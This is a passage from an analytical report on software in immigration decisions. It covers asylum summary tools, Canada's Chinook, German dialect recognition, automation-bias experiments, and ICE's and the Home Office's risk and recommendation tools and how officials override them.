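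A fair test would therefore compare hurried caseworkers who have a summary with equally hurried ones who do not. A caseworker reading a fifty-page transcript at the end of the day might overlook the police visit, and a summary that mentioned it would draw her attention to the right passage. Nobody has published a comparison of how often caseworkers miss important facts with and without ACS, so the tool could be improving or worsening their knowledge of cases.

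The argument is stronger for search tools. A new caseworker may not know which country note deals with leaflets in Iran, and APS can find it for her. For 82% of queries in the pilot, users said that APS provided sufficient information and references. This suggests that APS did point users to its sources, although the lawyers assumed that, like ACS, it did not. The design also requires caseworkers to open the full country note, but cannot ensure that they read it carefully.

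Even so, a search tool is limited by the material it searches. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that an academic who reviewed the Home Office's information on Colombia judged its sources generally good but found ChatGPT links in some of the references. He took these as signs that someone had used AI to find sources, and recommended more transparency about it. If the writer of a country note overlooks a source, a caseworker who checks APS against the note will not find that source there either.

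AI could also look for omissions. British immigration judges may use a restricted version of Copilot to review a decision and point out matters in the evidence that the decision has not addressed, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. A similar program could compare Yousefi's summary with the full transcript and list the answers that the summary left out. It would make mistakes too, but the list would give the caseworker specific answers to check.

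It is unclear whether ACS has saved time across the whole asylum system. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. These figures do not support the efficiency claim, but they do not show that ACS slowed anyone down either. The number of people waiting for an initial decision had halved in the year to June, so caseworkers had fewer claims to decide.

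### Condensed applications in Canada

Canada's immigration department uses a simpler tool, Chinook, for applications such as study permits and visitor visas. It is a spreadsheet program that displays condensed information from the department's main case system, so an officer can see details of many applications without opening each one. It also helps officers write their notes, partly by supplying standard wording for refusals. The department maintains that Chinook uses no AI and that officers still review the applications and make the decisions.

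Chinook copies existing information into columns, so it is much less likely than a language model to invent a fact. Its omissions are also more predictable. If the spreadsheet has no column for letters explaining unusual bank deposits, it will always omit them, and the department can train officers to look for them. ACS, by contrast, might include a fact in one summary and leave out a similar fact in the next.

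Officers face much the same choice as British caseworkers. Opening every document takes the time the spreadsheet was meant to save, but officers who rely on the spreadsheet may never read the applicant's explanation. Standard wording makes it harder to tell afterwards whether an officer read it, because one who found the explanation unconvincing could use the same sentence as one who never opened it. This problem has reached the Canadian courts.

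### Evidence that software creates in Germany

ACS and Chinook condense what an applicant has already supplied. Germany's asylum agency, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, uses software to produce new evidence about where applicants come from. Since 2017 the agency has used dialect recognition for some people without valid identity documents. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes, and the software estimates which language or dialect they are speaking.

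The official sees a report listing likely dialects with percentages and is supposed to treat it as one indication among others. Official German figures from 2018 put the error rate at roughly 15% to 20%. This average may hide differences between dialects, and between people who grew up in one place and those who have moved or belong to a minority.

How strongly a contradiction suggests a false claim depends on how common false claims are, as with flags on travellers. If 900 of every 1,000 applicants tested are honest about their origin, software with a 15% error rate could wrongly contradict 135 of them, more than the 100 dishonest applicants it could catch.

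A British caseworker who doubts a summary can open the transcript. A German official who doubts a dialect report can listen to the recording, but this helps only if she knows the dialects well. Otherwise, she can consult a human language expert, which takes time and money, or question the applicant more closely about his home town.

The agency has also searched applicants' phones. Its software produces a report on details such as the countries they called, the languages of their messages and the phone's recorded locations. The Society for Civil Rights, a German legal organisation, reported in 2019 that well over half of these reports were useless, about a third supported the applicant's account and only about 2% contradicted it. Such evidence can therefore help honest people who have lost their papers. But a phone may have had several owners, and people call relatives who have fled to other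 countries. An official who sees only a chart of calls by country cannot tell who made them or why.

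## Whether people catch a system's errors

A caseworker with the whole file in front of her may still follow the software when it is wrong. If she does, she fails the third condition behind the official claim, which is to judge the case independently. Researchers can test for this by giving people tasks with known answers and computer advice that is sometimes wrong. Asylum claims have no known answers, so the experiments use other tasks, such as matching faces, judging teachers and choosing between job applicants.

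### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead people to make errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission means acting on incorrect advice that other evidence contradicts. A caseworker would make one if she refused Esi Boateng, the invented visa applicant, over a false match while both dates of birth were on her screen. An error of omission means failing to act because the system raised no alert. The caseworker would make one if a summary left out the police visit to Kamran Yousefi's brother and she skimmed past it in the transcript.

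Errors of commission are easier to study than errors of omission, because a participant either accepts the system's wrong answer or doesn't. The experiments closest to border work mostly measure errors of commission, so they are a better guide to whether people catch false matches than to whether they notice incomplete summaries.

According to the research Green surveys, both experts and lay people show automation bias, even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. The British rule that asylum caseworkers must read all the evidence is an instruction of this kind. Explaining the software to its users has not reliably helped either. In some studies, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

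Practice may not teach people to catch a system's errors. Walter (2023) describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect output. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, reports what may be the same experiment. People worked with an algorithm over several rounds and received an explanation of it, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

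People also make the opposite mistake and reject a system's good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The same reviewer can accept some of the software's errors and overrule some of its correct answers.

### How a computer's answer changes what people see in two faces

Border officers compare travellers with their passport photographs, sometimes after software has done the same. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how an earlier answer affects the person who checks it. In May 2019 they recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, then excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs.

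The remaining volunteers looked at 12 pairs of unfamiliar faces on paper and rated how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so half the labels were wrong.

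| Label on the pair | Pairs of different people judged to be the same | Pairs of the same person judged to be the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs labelled "same person" and 17% of those labelled "different people". That difference could matter a great deal at an airport, where a false match can let someone travel on another person's passport or, in a watchlist search, get the wrong traveller detained. But volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the false matches the label suggested, so most were not just copying it.

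The researchers also examined why the label had an effect, and found that it changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces the same. Around the middle of the scale, it moved answers by a full step, for example from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain". The volunteers' ability to tell faces apart stayed about the same, so the label does not seem to have distracted them from the faces. Telling officers to look harder might therefore achieve little.

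A label from a human had nearly the same effect as one from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted another person's ability to identify someone than a computer's. A colleague's note on a file could presumably sway an officer in the same way. The danger comes from seeing an answer before forming one's own, which software makes routine.

### Good software with a person checking it

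Howard's labels were much less accurate than real face recognition, and people might reasonably treat a better system differently. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, simulated more accurate systems and placed most of the errors on pairs that were hardest for a real system. In five online experiments, British adults judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84. For the second set, some of them saw the simulated system's answer and were told to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

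| Accuracy of the system alone | People before they had the system | People with the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 90.5%, with errors on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, with errors on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

The accurate systems improved people's performance considerably, so a government that compared officers with and without such a tool could truthfully report a benefit. But every accurate system would have done better without a human checking it, because participants overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones.

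When the system gave the wrong answer, participants became less accurate on the pairs that people find easy, where human review should have worked best. Carragher and Hancock had expected participants to spot the system's errors on these pairs and outperform it, because people had judged each pair correctly about 90% of the time or more before the experiment.

People performed about as well with the least accurate system as without it, even in a later experiment in which they were told only that it would be right on "most" trials. They could apparently tell that it was unreliable, perhaps because some of its mistakes were obvious. Telling people how accurate a good system was did not measurably improve their use of it, and neither did showing them its score for how similar the two faces were.

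### When review adds more errors than it removes

A simple formula explains how a checker can improve a bad system and spoil a good one. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. If each case has one right and one wrong outcome, the error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

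The first half of the formula counts the errors that reviewers miss, and the second half counts the errors that they introduce.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but wrongly overturn 5% of its correct outputs. They would fix 40 errors but introduce 45, leaving 105 wrong outcomes, or 10.5%, slightly more than the 10% without review. If they caught 60% of the errors and still overturned 5% of the correct outputs, the error rate would fall to 8.5%.

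Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which in this example means that reviewers have to catch more than 45% of the system's errors.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is for reviewers to fix more errors than they introduce. If the system errs in only 20 of 1,000 cases, the same reviewers, who catch 40% of errors and overturn 5% of correct outputs, will fix 8 errors and introduce 49, raising the error rate from 2% to 6.1%. Even if they caught all 20 errors, they would still introduce more than they fixed. A ministry that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that a review process that worked with the old version will still be worthwhile.

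Carragher and Hancock's results fit this pattern. Two of their systems were wrong 9.5% of the time, but participants who checked them were wrong about 17% of the time. Participants must therefore have rejected at least 8% of these systems' correct answers, and as many as 19% if they caught every error. With the system that was wrong 45% of the time, participants' checks reduced the error rate to about 26%.

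The formula counts all mistakes equally, which few people would do in asylum cases. Suppose the 40 errors that reviewers fix are refusals of people who would face persecution, and the 45 they introduce are grants to people who would have been safe at home. Review then raises the error rate but protects 40 people from being sent into danger, and someone who cares most about that would keep it. If reviewers instead corrected mistaken grants and introduced mistaken refusals, the same total would be a strong argument against review.

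### Why a low override rate proves little

A low override rate can come from accurate software or from deferential officials, so by itself it proves neither. For example, officials at two agencies could each overrule 20 of every 1,000 recommendations. At the first agency, the software makes 20 mistakes and the officials catch them all, so no errors remain. At the second, the software makes 100 mistakes, and the officials catch 10 but wrongly overturn 10 correct recommendations, which leaves 100 errors, as many as the software made by itself.

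A higher override rate is no more informative. In the example with a final error rate of 10.5%, reviewers overrule 85 of every 1,000 outputs, and more than half of these overrides are mistakes. Interpreting an override rate requires knowing how often the software and the officials were right. The records of real detention decisions are difficult to interpret for the same reason.

### Selective adherence

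Reviewers may also trust a recommendation more when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. This could be more harmful than deferring to every recommendation, because reviewers would correct the software's errors for some groups of people but not for others.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested both kinds of bias in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that other evidence contradicted. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They found no automation bias, in the sense that participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

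This finding compares two sources of advice, so it does not show that advice had no influence. Howard and colleagues also found that humans and computers swayed people equally, and in their experiment the influence was substantial. An official who gives a risk score no more weight than a colleague's opinion may still give it too much.

A second Dutch experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

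The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Civil servants resemble caseworkers more than the earlier participants did, so the result supports human review. But they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist this bias, though the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

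### Professionals who often ignored the software and still followed its bias

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who make comparable decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

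About a third of the professionals had no software. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Even when a system rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system.

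The biased generic system nevertheless changed the overall result. Without software, the professionals tended to favour women over men. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians. Officials can therefore often depart from a system's recommendations and still reproduce its bias, because a slight push in the same direction adds up over many decisions, even if no single decision looks like deference.

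Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they followed the generic system more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because in their own analysis the professionals' stated preferences for men or women, and for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about equally with and without software. The experiment does give good evidence that personal prejudice persists when a fair system is introduced.

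In a summary for policymakers, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for oversight in which one person judges one pair of applicants at a time. It did not test oversight by a supervisor who adds up the results by gender or nationality and could have noticed the problem that way.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but an asylum caseworker could easily share this outlook. If her office expects applicants to lie, and the software wrongly flags one as a liar, she will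 see the error as sound policy. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight, lists among common mistakes the assumption that operators know what to do or will have "fitting intentions".

### What helped people catch errors

The best-known counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores reports of possible child abuse and neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. Green, who is generally pessimistic about human oversight, acknowledges a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was incorrect, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

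This evidence is valuable because it comes from staff handling real cases. They probably caught errors because they had information besides the score. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so a score that didn't fit these facts stood out. They also had the discretion to act on their doubts.

In the face-matching experiments, by contrast, the reviewer and the software had only the same two pictures. Carragher and Hancock found that people and a real face recognition system tended to struggle with the same pairs, although the overlap was only modest for pairs of different people. Researchers quoted in the Lucy Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* report that humans and AI usually judge the similarity of faces in the same way, and that people who are good at recognising faces agree with the AI more closely. An agency that picks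 the officers who are best at recognising faces to check the software will get reviewers who make fewer mistakes of their own, but they may share more of the software's mistakes.

An airport officer can get round this by using evidence that the camera lacks, such as the traveller's answer to a question or another document. The staff who rejected at least five out of six matches in the EU's screening of airline passengers also compared the software's output with other information.

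Combining human and software judgments can also improve accuracy when each is made independently. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which a weighted average of such judgments was more accurate than either the human or the computer judgments alone. This differs from reviewing a recommendation because the person contributes her own judgment but doesn't make the final decision.

### How far the findings apply to asylum caseworkers

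Most of the face-matching participants were volunteers with little at stake, but the evidence on trained professionals is not very encouraging. In a 2014 study that Carragher and Hancock cite, passport officers were on average no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, although individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. In another, passport reviewers who used face recognition in their daily work had to find a person in a list of eight candidates that the software had selected. They made mistakes on more than half the trials, and so did students.

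Police officers in London had a similar problem outside the laboratory. Green cites an observational study of live face recognition in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Working conditions could make review better or worse than in an experiment. Howard's volunteers had as much time as they liked, whereas officers at a border may have seconds. But officials, unlike anonymous participants, answer for their mistakes and may take more care as a result. None of these experiments gave people a daily quota, which is probably the most important difference from a British asylum office.

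Errors are also rarer in practice than in most experiments. Half of the face pairs in the laboratory showed different people, but almost every traveller at an airport carries her own passport. An officer who goes weeks without seeing an impostor may stop expecting one. Mueller (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* that software can help with this. Howard and colleagues also worry that, because gates usually reject travellers for innocent reasons, officers may get used to explaining rejections away and wave through the rare person whom the software correctly stopped.

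Asylum decisions differ from all these tasks because the caseworker seldom finds out whether she was right. The participants who discounted a bad face recognition system could see some of its errors. A caseworker whose tool gives a misleading account of the danger in Iran may use it for years without learning that it is unreliable. For the same reason, nobody can calculate *d* or *w* for asylum decisions as a whole.

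Software can influence a decision even when it makes no errors. Green describes simulated court decisions in which judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. An asylum tool that lists inconsistencies in an applicant's story could likewise lead a caseworker to focus more on the applicant's credibility and less on the danger he faces, even if every inconsistency were real.

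The experiments are hardest to apply to language models, which now supply much of the advice in British asylum work. Howard's volunteers reviewed a two-word label, and the professionals in Italy and Germany reviewed a grade. A summary gives the caseworker nothing so definite to accept or reject. It may be accurate throughout but leave out the fact that matters, so she can agree with all of it and still make an error of omission. She may also find it hard to form an independent view after reading it, because it supplies both the facts of the case and a view of them.

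## When officials overrule a recommendation

An official who spots a mistake can correct it only if she has the power to change the result. There is unusually good evidence of how this power works in two enforcement systems. In the United States, ICE uses a risk tool to help decide whom to hold in immigration detention, and researchers have obtained records of more than a million of the tool's assessments. In Britain, campaigners have obtained training manuals for IPIC, the Home Office tool that recommends enforcement action.

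### How ICE decides whom to detain

ICE began testing its Risk Classification Assessment in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Officers had to complete it for almost every adult they took into custody, between 350,000 and 450,000 people a year according to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020). Evans and Koulish got the tool's scoring rules only after suing DHS, which had first said it had no records of how the tool worked.

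Suppose ICE arrests Luis Herrera, a roofer who has lived in Houston for fifteen years and has two recent convictions for driving without a licence. His case goes through these steps:

1. An officer asks about special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child.
2. The software checks whether the law makes detention mandatory, for example because of certain convictions.
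3. It rates Herrera's risk to public safety as low, medium or high, mostly from his criminal record.
4. It rates the risk that he will abscond in the same way. At first this depended largely on his answers about matters such as family and a stable address.
5. It combines the two ratings into a recommendation. The original options were release, detention with the chance to pay a bond and leave, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine".
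6. The officer agrees or disagrees, and must give reasons for disagreeing.
7. A supervisor reviews the case and makes the final decision.

The officer can therefore object, but only the supervisor can decide. When detention is mandatory, neither has a choice. Evans and Koulish found that the software sometimes misidentified who was subject to mandatory detention. It included people facing removal on charges related to domestic violence, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law. An official who trusted the software would have believed she could not release them, even though the law allowed her to.

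Officials also had good reasons to overrule the tool. DHS acknowledged that the tool ignored several relevant facts, including threats to national security, how long someone had lived in the country lawfully, and whether their nationality made removal unlikely. But supervisors were also trained to override the tool when it conflicted with their local office's policy on detention and bond. Some overrides therefore followed a standing policy and did not mean that anyone had looked at the person's case afresh.

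### Officials objected most to low-risk ratings

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. They measured how often officials disagreed with it, and compared a version in use during the 2012 presidential election with one in use before the 2016 election.

| Version of the algorithm | Disagreement when it rated the security risk low | Disagreement when it rated the security risk high |
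| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3, from 2012 | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, up to the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Over time, officials disputed both low and high ratings less often, but they almost stopped disputing high ones. By 2016, they were about twelve times as likely to dispute a low rating as a high one.

Koulish and Calvo estimated how much of this gap came from measurable differences between the two groups of cases, such as flight risk, the office's workload and the time to the nearest election. These differences explained 10.2 of the 14.9 percentage points under the earlier version and 8.7 of the 18.6 under the later one. Koulish and Calvo call the unexplained remainder "punitive bias".

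The remainder could also include objections made for good reasons that the data do not record, such as something alarming in a person's file. However, most of the facts that DHS admitted leaving out of the tool would normally favour release, so they do little to explain why officials objected to low ratings. A more serious difficulty is that someone with a low security rating could still have a high flight risk, and the tool might then recommend detention. The table does not separate officials who wanted to detain such a person from those who wanted to release him.

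Events outside the case also affected officers' decisions. As the 2016 election approached, officers' rate of disagreement with the algorithm rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the algorithm stayed the same. The decline in disagreement after the 2012 election is weaker evidence of a political effect, because officers were also getting used to a new tool.

On 26 September 2016 the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Over the surrounding 44 days, officers disputed 26% of low-risk ratings on average, but 43.5% the day after the announcement and 53.1% the day after that. The effect was brief, and its size is uncertain because the paper's statistical model puts the average for the same weeks at 7.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the daily figures.

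Workload had no consistent effect. A larger caseload was associated with a smaller unexplained gap under the earlier version, perhaps because writing an objection takes time, but with a larger gap under the later one. Under the later version, the gap was also larger in offices that had handled more high-risk cases. Koulish and Calvo suggest that an officer who has just read a violent offender's file may judge the next person more harshly.

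An election date or another detainee's file has no bearing on whether Herrera is dangerous. The officials in this study often disagreed with the software, but they seem to have done so partly for reasons unrelated to the person whose case they were deciding.

### How the objections changed the tool

ICE's managers treated frequent overrides as a fault in the software. In January 2014, headquarters told field offices about changes to the algorithm that it hoped would bring a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". Because its officials had been stricter than the tool, ICE made the tool stricter. One change gave more weight to criminal records, so that fewer people received a low security rating.

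The override rate is a poor measure of such a change. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 1,000 people, and officials detain 300 of them anyway. Managers then raise the score for a kind of conviction that 400 of the 1,000 share, including all 300 detainees. The tool now recommends detaining those 400, and officials follow every recommendation. The override rate has fallen from 30% to zero, but nobody has checked whether the 300 were dangerous, and 100 people whom officials would have released are now in detention.

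Koulish and Evans (2020) write in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, a report on New York, that ICE has said it judges its risk-rating tool by how often officers override it. ICE could instead have tested its ratings against what people did after release. They asked for the evidence behind the tool's risk factors, their weights and later changes, but received nothing that showed where the scoring came from.

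Government policy and officers' preferences both influenced the tool. In February 2015 ICE rewrote it to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities, which focused on recent arrivals and people with criminal records. The date of entry replaced nearly all the earlier measures of flight risk, including family and community ties, so some people became more likely to be rated high-risk simply because they had arrived after 1 January 2014. ICE also stopped counting most traffic offences towards the public safety score, which made the tool more lenient towards people like Herrera.

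The recommendation in his case would have depended on the version of the tool. In 2013 his two convictions would have given him a medium safety rating, and the tool might well have left the decision to a supervisor. In 2016 he could have scored low on both risks, and in that case the tool would have recommended release. By July 2017 it could no longer recommend release for anyone, whatever their scores.

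### When the tool stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. It also cut the share of cases that the tool referred to supervisors by two-thirds. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. DHS said it made the change to match an executive order by President Trump on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesman pointed out that staff could still override the tool, as Above the Law's *ICE rigged its vetting tool to make sure it can always keep immigrants locked up* (2018) reported.

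Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions under the old version to about 5% after the change. Officials had the same power to release people as before, so the change should have made little difference if they had been judging each case independently.

To test whether the software caused this drop, Hausman compared cases just before and just after 5 June, because a comparison of 2016 with 2018 would also have picked up the effects of a new government and its arrest policies. People whom ICE arrested in the first days of June were probably much like those it arrested a week later, and the same officers handled both groups. The president's order was already more than four months old, and gradual political pressure would have reduced releases slowly, but they dropped suddenly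 when the software changed.

This is strong evidence that the software mattered, but it does not isolate the effect of the missing release option. ICE changed the referrals at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. An instruction to officers on the same day could also have contributed.

Hausman's figures also show that before the change, officials overrode release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. This supports Koulish and Calvo's view that disagreement usually made decisions harsher. After the change, officers became slightly more willing to release people against the tool's advice, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them. An officer who saw that a detention recommendation was wrong could therefore object and still fail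 to get the person released.

Job security and rank may affect how often officials overrule recommendations. In one American study that Hausman cites, criminal court judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release defendants and more than half of recommendations to detain them. Judges are independent, whereas ICE officers answer to supervisors who can reverse their decisions. Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may explain why officers hardly ever rejected a recommendation to detain.

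In an earlier case, New York officials kept a power but almost stopped using it. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) filed a court declaration dating the removal of bond recommendations to about February 2015. Koulish and Evans report that in 2014 ICE's New York office set bond for 559 of the 3,920 detainees who were legally eligible for release, and in 2016 for one of 1,525. These yearly totals are weaker causal evidence than Hausman's comparison, because the 2015 revision accompanied a wider change in enforcement policy.

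In New York, supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with low safety ratings in February 2017, and almost 40% by May. Koulish and Evans argue that these overrides helped to bring about the new version of the software in June. DHS cites only the executive order in its explanation, but both may have played a part. In New York, at least, officials were already moving towards detaining nearly everyone before the software changed.

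Some accounts exaggerate the new version's effect. Above the Law wrote that it had caused detentions to triple in 2017, but ICE was already detaining about 90% of the people in Hausman's data, so the detention rate could not have tripled. Koulish and Evans report a tripling only for people with no criminal history, and attribute the rise in low-risk detainees partly to broader arrests.

A defender of the change could say that an elected government is entitled to detain more people, and that software applies its policy more evenly than thousands of officers would. Hausman objects mainly to the secrecy, arguing that governments should announce such a policy, as they should when they change policy by other means. Koulish and Evans object to the policy itself. They argue that a tool that can never recommend release defeats the requirement in American regulations that ICE assess danger and flight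 risk case by case when detention is discretionary.

### An audit of the decisions to release

In June 2024 the DHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published an audit of how ICE used the tool. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people in the 2022 and 2023 financial years, and ICE released 11,754 of them, about 3%. In a sample of 266 of these releases, auditors found that staff had not sufficiently justified 190.

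If an official justifies a release poorly, the release may still be correct, but someone reading the record later cannot tell whether the official noticed an error in the tool, followed a local policy or ran out of detention space.

The auditors were concerned that ICE might be releasing dangerous people. Of those it released, 328 were rated a high risk to public safety and 11,608 a high flight risk. The second figure is less alarming if the tool was still treating recent arrival as a sign of high flight risk, as it had since 2015.

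The sample contained no decisions in which officials followed a recommendation to detain, though there were more than 327,000 of them. Officials do not have to write a reason for agreeing, so an auditor would have had much less written evidence of whether they had thought about these cases.

Auditors also found that officers had not completed the assessment for a third of the people ICE detained in 2023. The New York and Newark offices completed it every time, but the Denver office did so in fewer than 25% of cases. Officers in Houston told the auditors that each field office could "do things their way". The national override rate leaves out many detention decisions because there was no recommendation to override.

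In January 2017, ICE disbanded the office that oversaw the tool, and it never reassigned that office's work. ICE accepted the Inspector General's recommendation to put an office in charge. The recommendation is listed as still open in the online entry for the audit, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*.

### The cost of rejecting an IPIC recommendation

The best evidence from Britain concerns the work officials must do to disagree with a recommendation. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a legal complaint by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, draws on Home Office training manuals that the group and several lawyers obtained through freedom of information requests.

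IPIC applies written rules to immigration records and does not use machine learning. Each set of rules is for a particular kind of enforcement work, such as preparing people for removal, tracing those who have lost contact or dealing with failed applications to the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The software picks out people who meet the conditions and recommends an action. A manager assigns the cases to a group of caseworkers, who accept or reject each recommendation or, under some sets of rules, put it on hold.

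A hypothetical caseworker, Helen Marsh, receives a recommendation from IPIC to begin preparing a man for removal. Under the manual, she is to check his details, including his family status and any vulnerability, and consult the main case records. She can accept the recommendation without explaining why, but if she rejects it, she must choose a reason from a menu and can add a comment. After rejecting it, she must also update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend him again.

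Under the rules for preparing removals, Marsh also has five days to reverse her acceptance of a recommendation, but 20 days to reverse a rejection. If she wrongly accepts a recommendation and discovers a pending asylum claim a week later, she can no longer reverse her decision in IPIC's review screen.

Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls these features "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. For a caseworker with a long queue, even a menu and an extra update may be enough to discourage her from rejecting a recommendation when she is unsure. The difference is small in any one case, but it always favours enforcement.

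There are innocent explanations too. According to the manuals, the reasons for rejection help to identify problems in the rules or the data. The limit for accepted cases might be shorter because staff are about to act on them. The Home Office could still collect these reasons and also ask caseworkers for a reason when they accept a recommendation. It would then learn whether they had checked for an asylum claim, although hurried caseworkers might choose the same stock reason every time.

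The manuals show how the Home Office designed the choice, but not how caseworkers respond to it. Managers can produce reports on how their groups have used IPIC, so the department should be able to calculate how often caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations. To measure the effect of the design, it could ask half the groups to explain acceptances as well as rejections and see whether those groups rejected more recommendations. As the face-matching experiments showed, it would also have to check whether any extra rejections were correct.

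### The tool for reviewing ankle tags

The Home Office used a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, for people who had to wear a GPS ankle tag while on immigration bail. Officials must review every three months whether the monitoring is still appropriate. From November 2022 the tool calculated a "harm score", which set the minimum time a person would wear the tag. It then recommended either keeping the person on the tag or moving them to a handheld tracker that requires a fingerprint scan several times a day.

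Privacy International argues that the tool gave reviewers too narrow a choice. They could accept or reject the recommendation, but both of the usual options involved tracking the person round the clock. An official who thought the person no longer needed tracking at all would have had to consider an option the tool had not proposed. ICE's tool similarly narrowed the options when it stopped recommending release.

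Caseworkers entered much of the tool's information by hand, and the tool then filled in parts of the form recording the review's outcome. Filling these in automatically may have saved typing, but it would make it harder to tell from the form what the reviewer had thought about for herself.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was not enough evidence that it made reviews more efficient. Privacy International disputes this. It has a letter that the department sent to a law firm in May 2024, which refers to a recommendation by an automated support tool in an individual's case. The letter could concern an earlier review or a different tool, so it does not show whether the department was still using the tool. The department carried out 1,768 reviews in the twelve weeks to mid-August 2023, and says it used the tool in all of them.

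### The Home Office's position and the complaint

The Home Office maintains that IPIC only makes recommendations. It told the ICO that staff are "encouraged to reject the recommendation where they deem the action is not appropriate". It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework systems. This step gives staff a second chance to catch a mistake if they look at the case again, but it adds very little if Marsh merely copies her own decision from one system to another.

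The ICO broadly accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC in November 2024, when it ruled on a freedom of information dispute between the department and Privacy International. It found that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, did no profiling and merely suggested which cases to prioritise. Privacy International replies that the ICO did not explain these findings and that the Home Office had accepted in its own data protection assessment that IPIC involved profiling. The ruling concerned which documents the Home Office had to disclose. The ICO treated IPIC's compliance with data protection law as a separate question.

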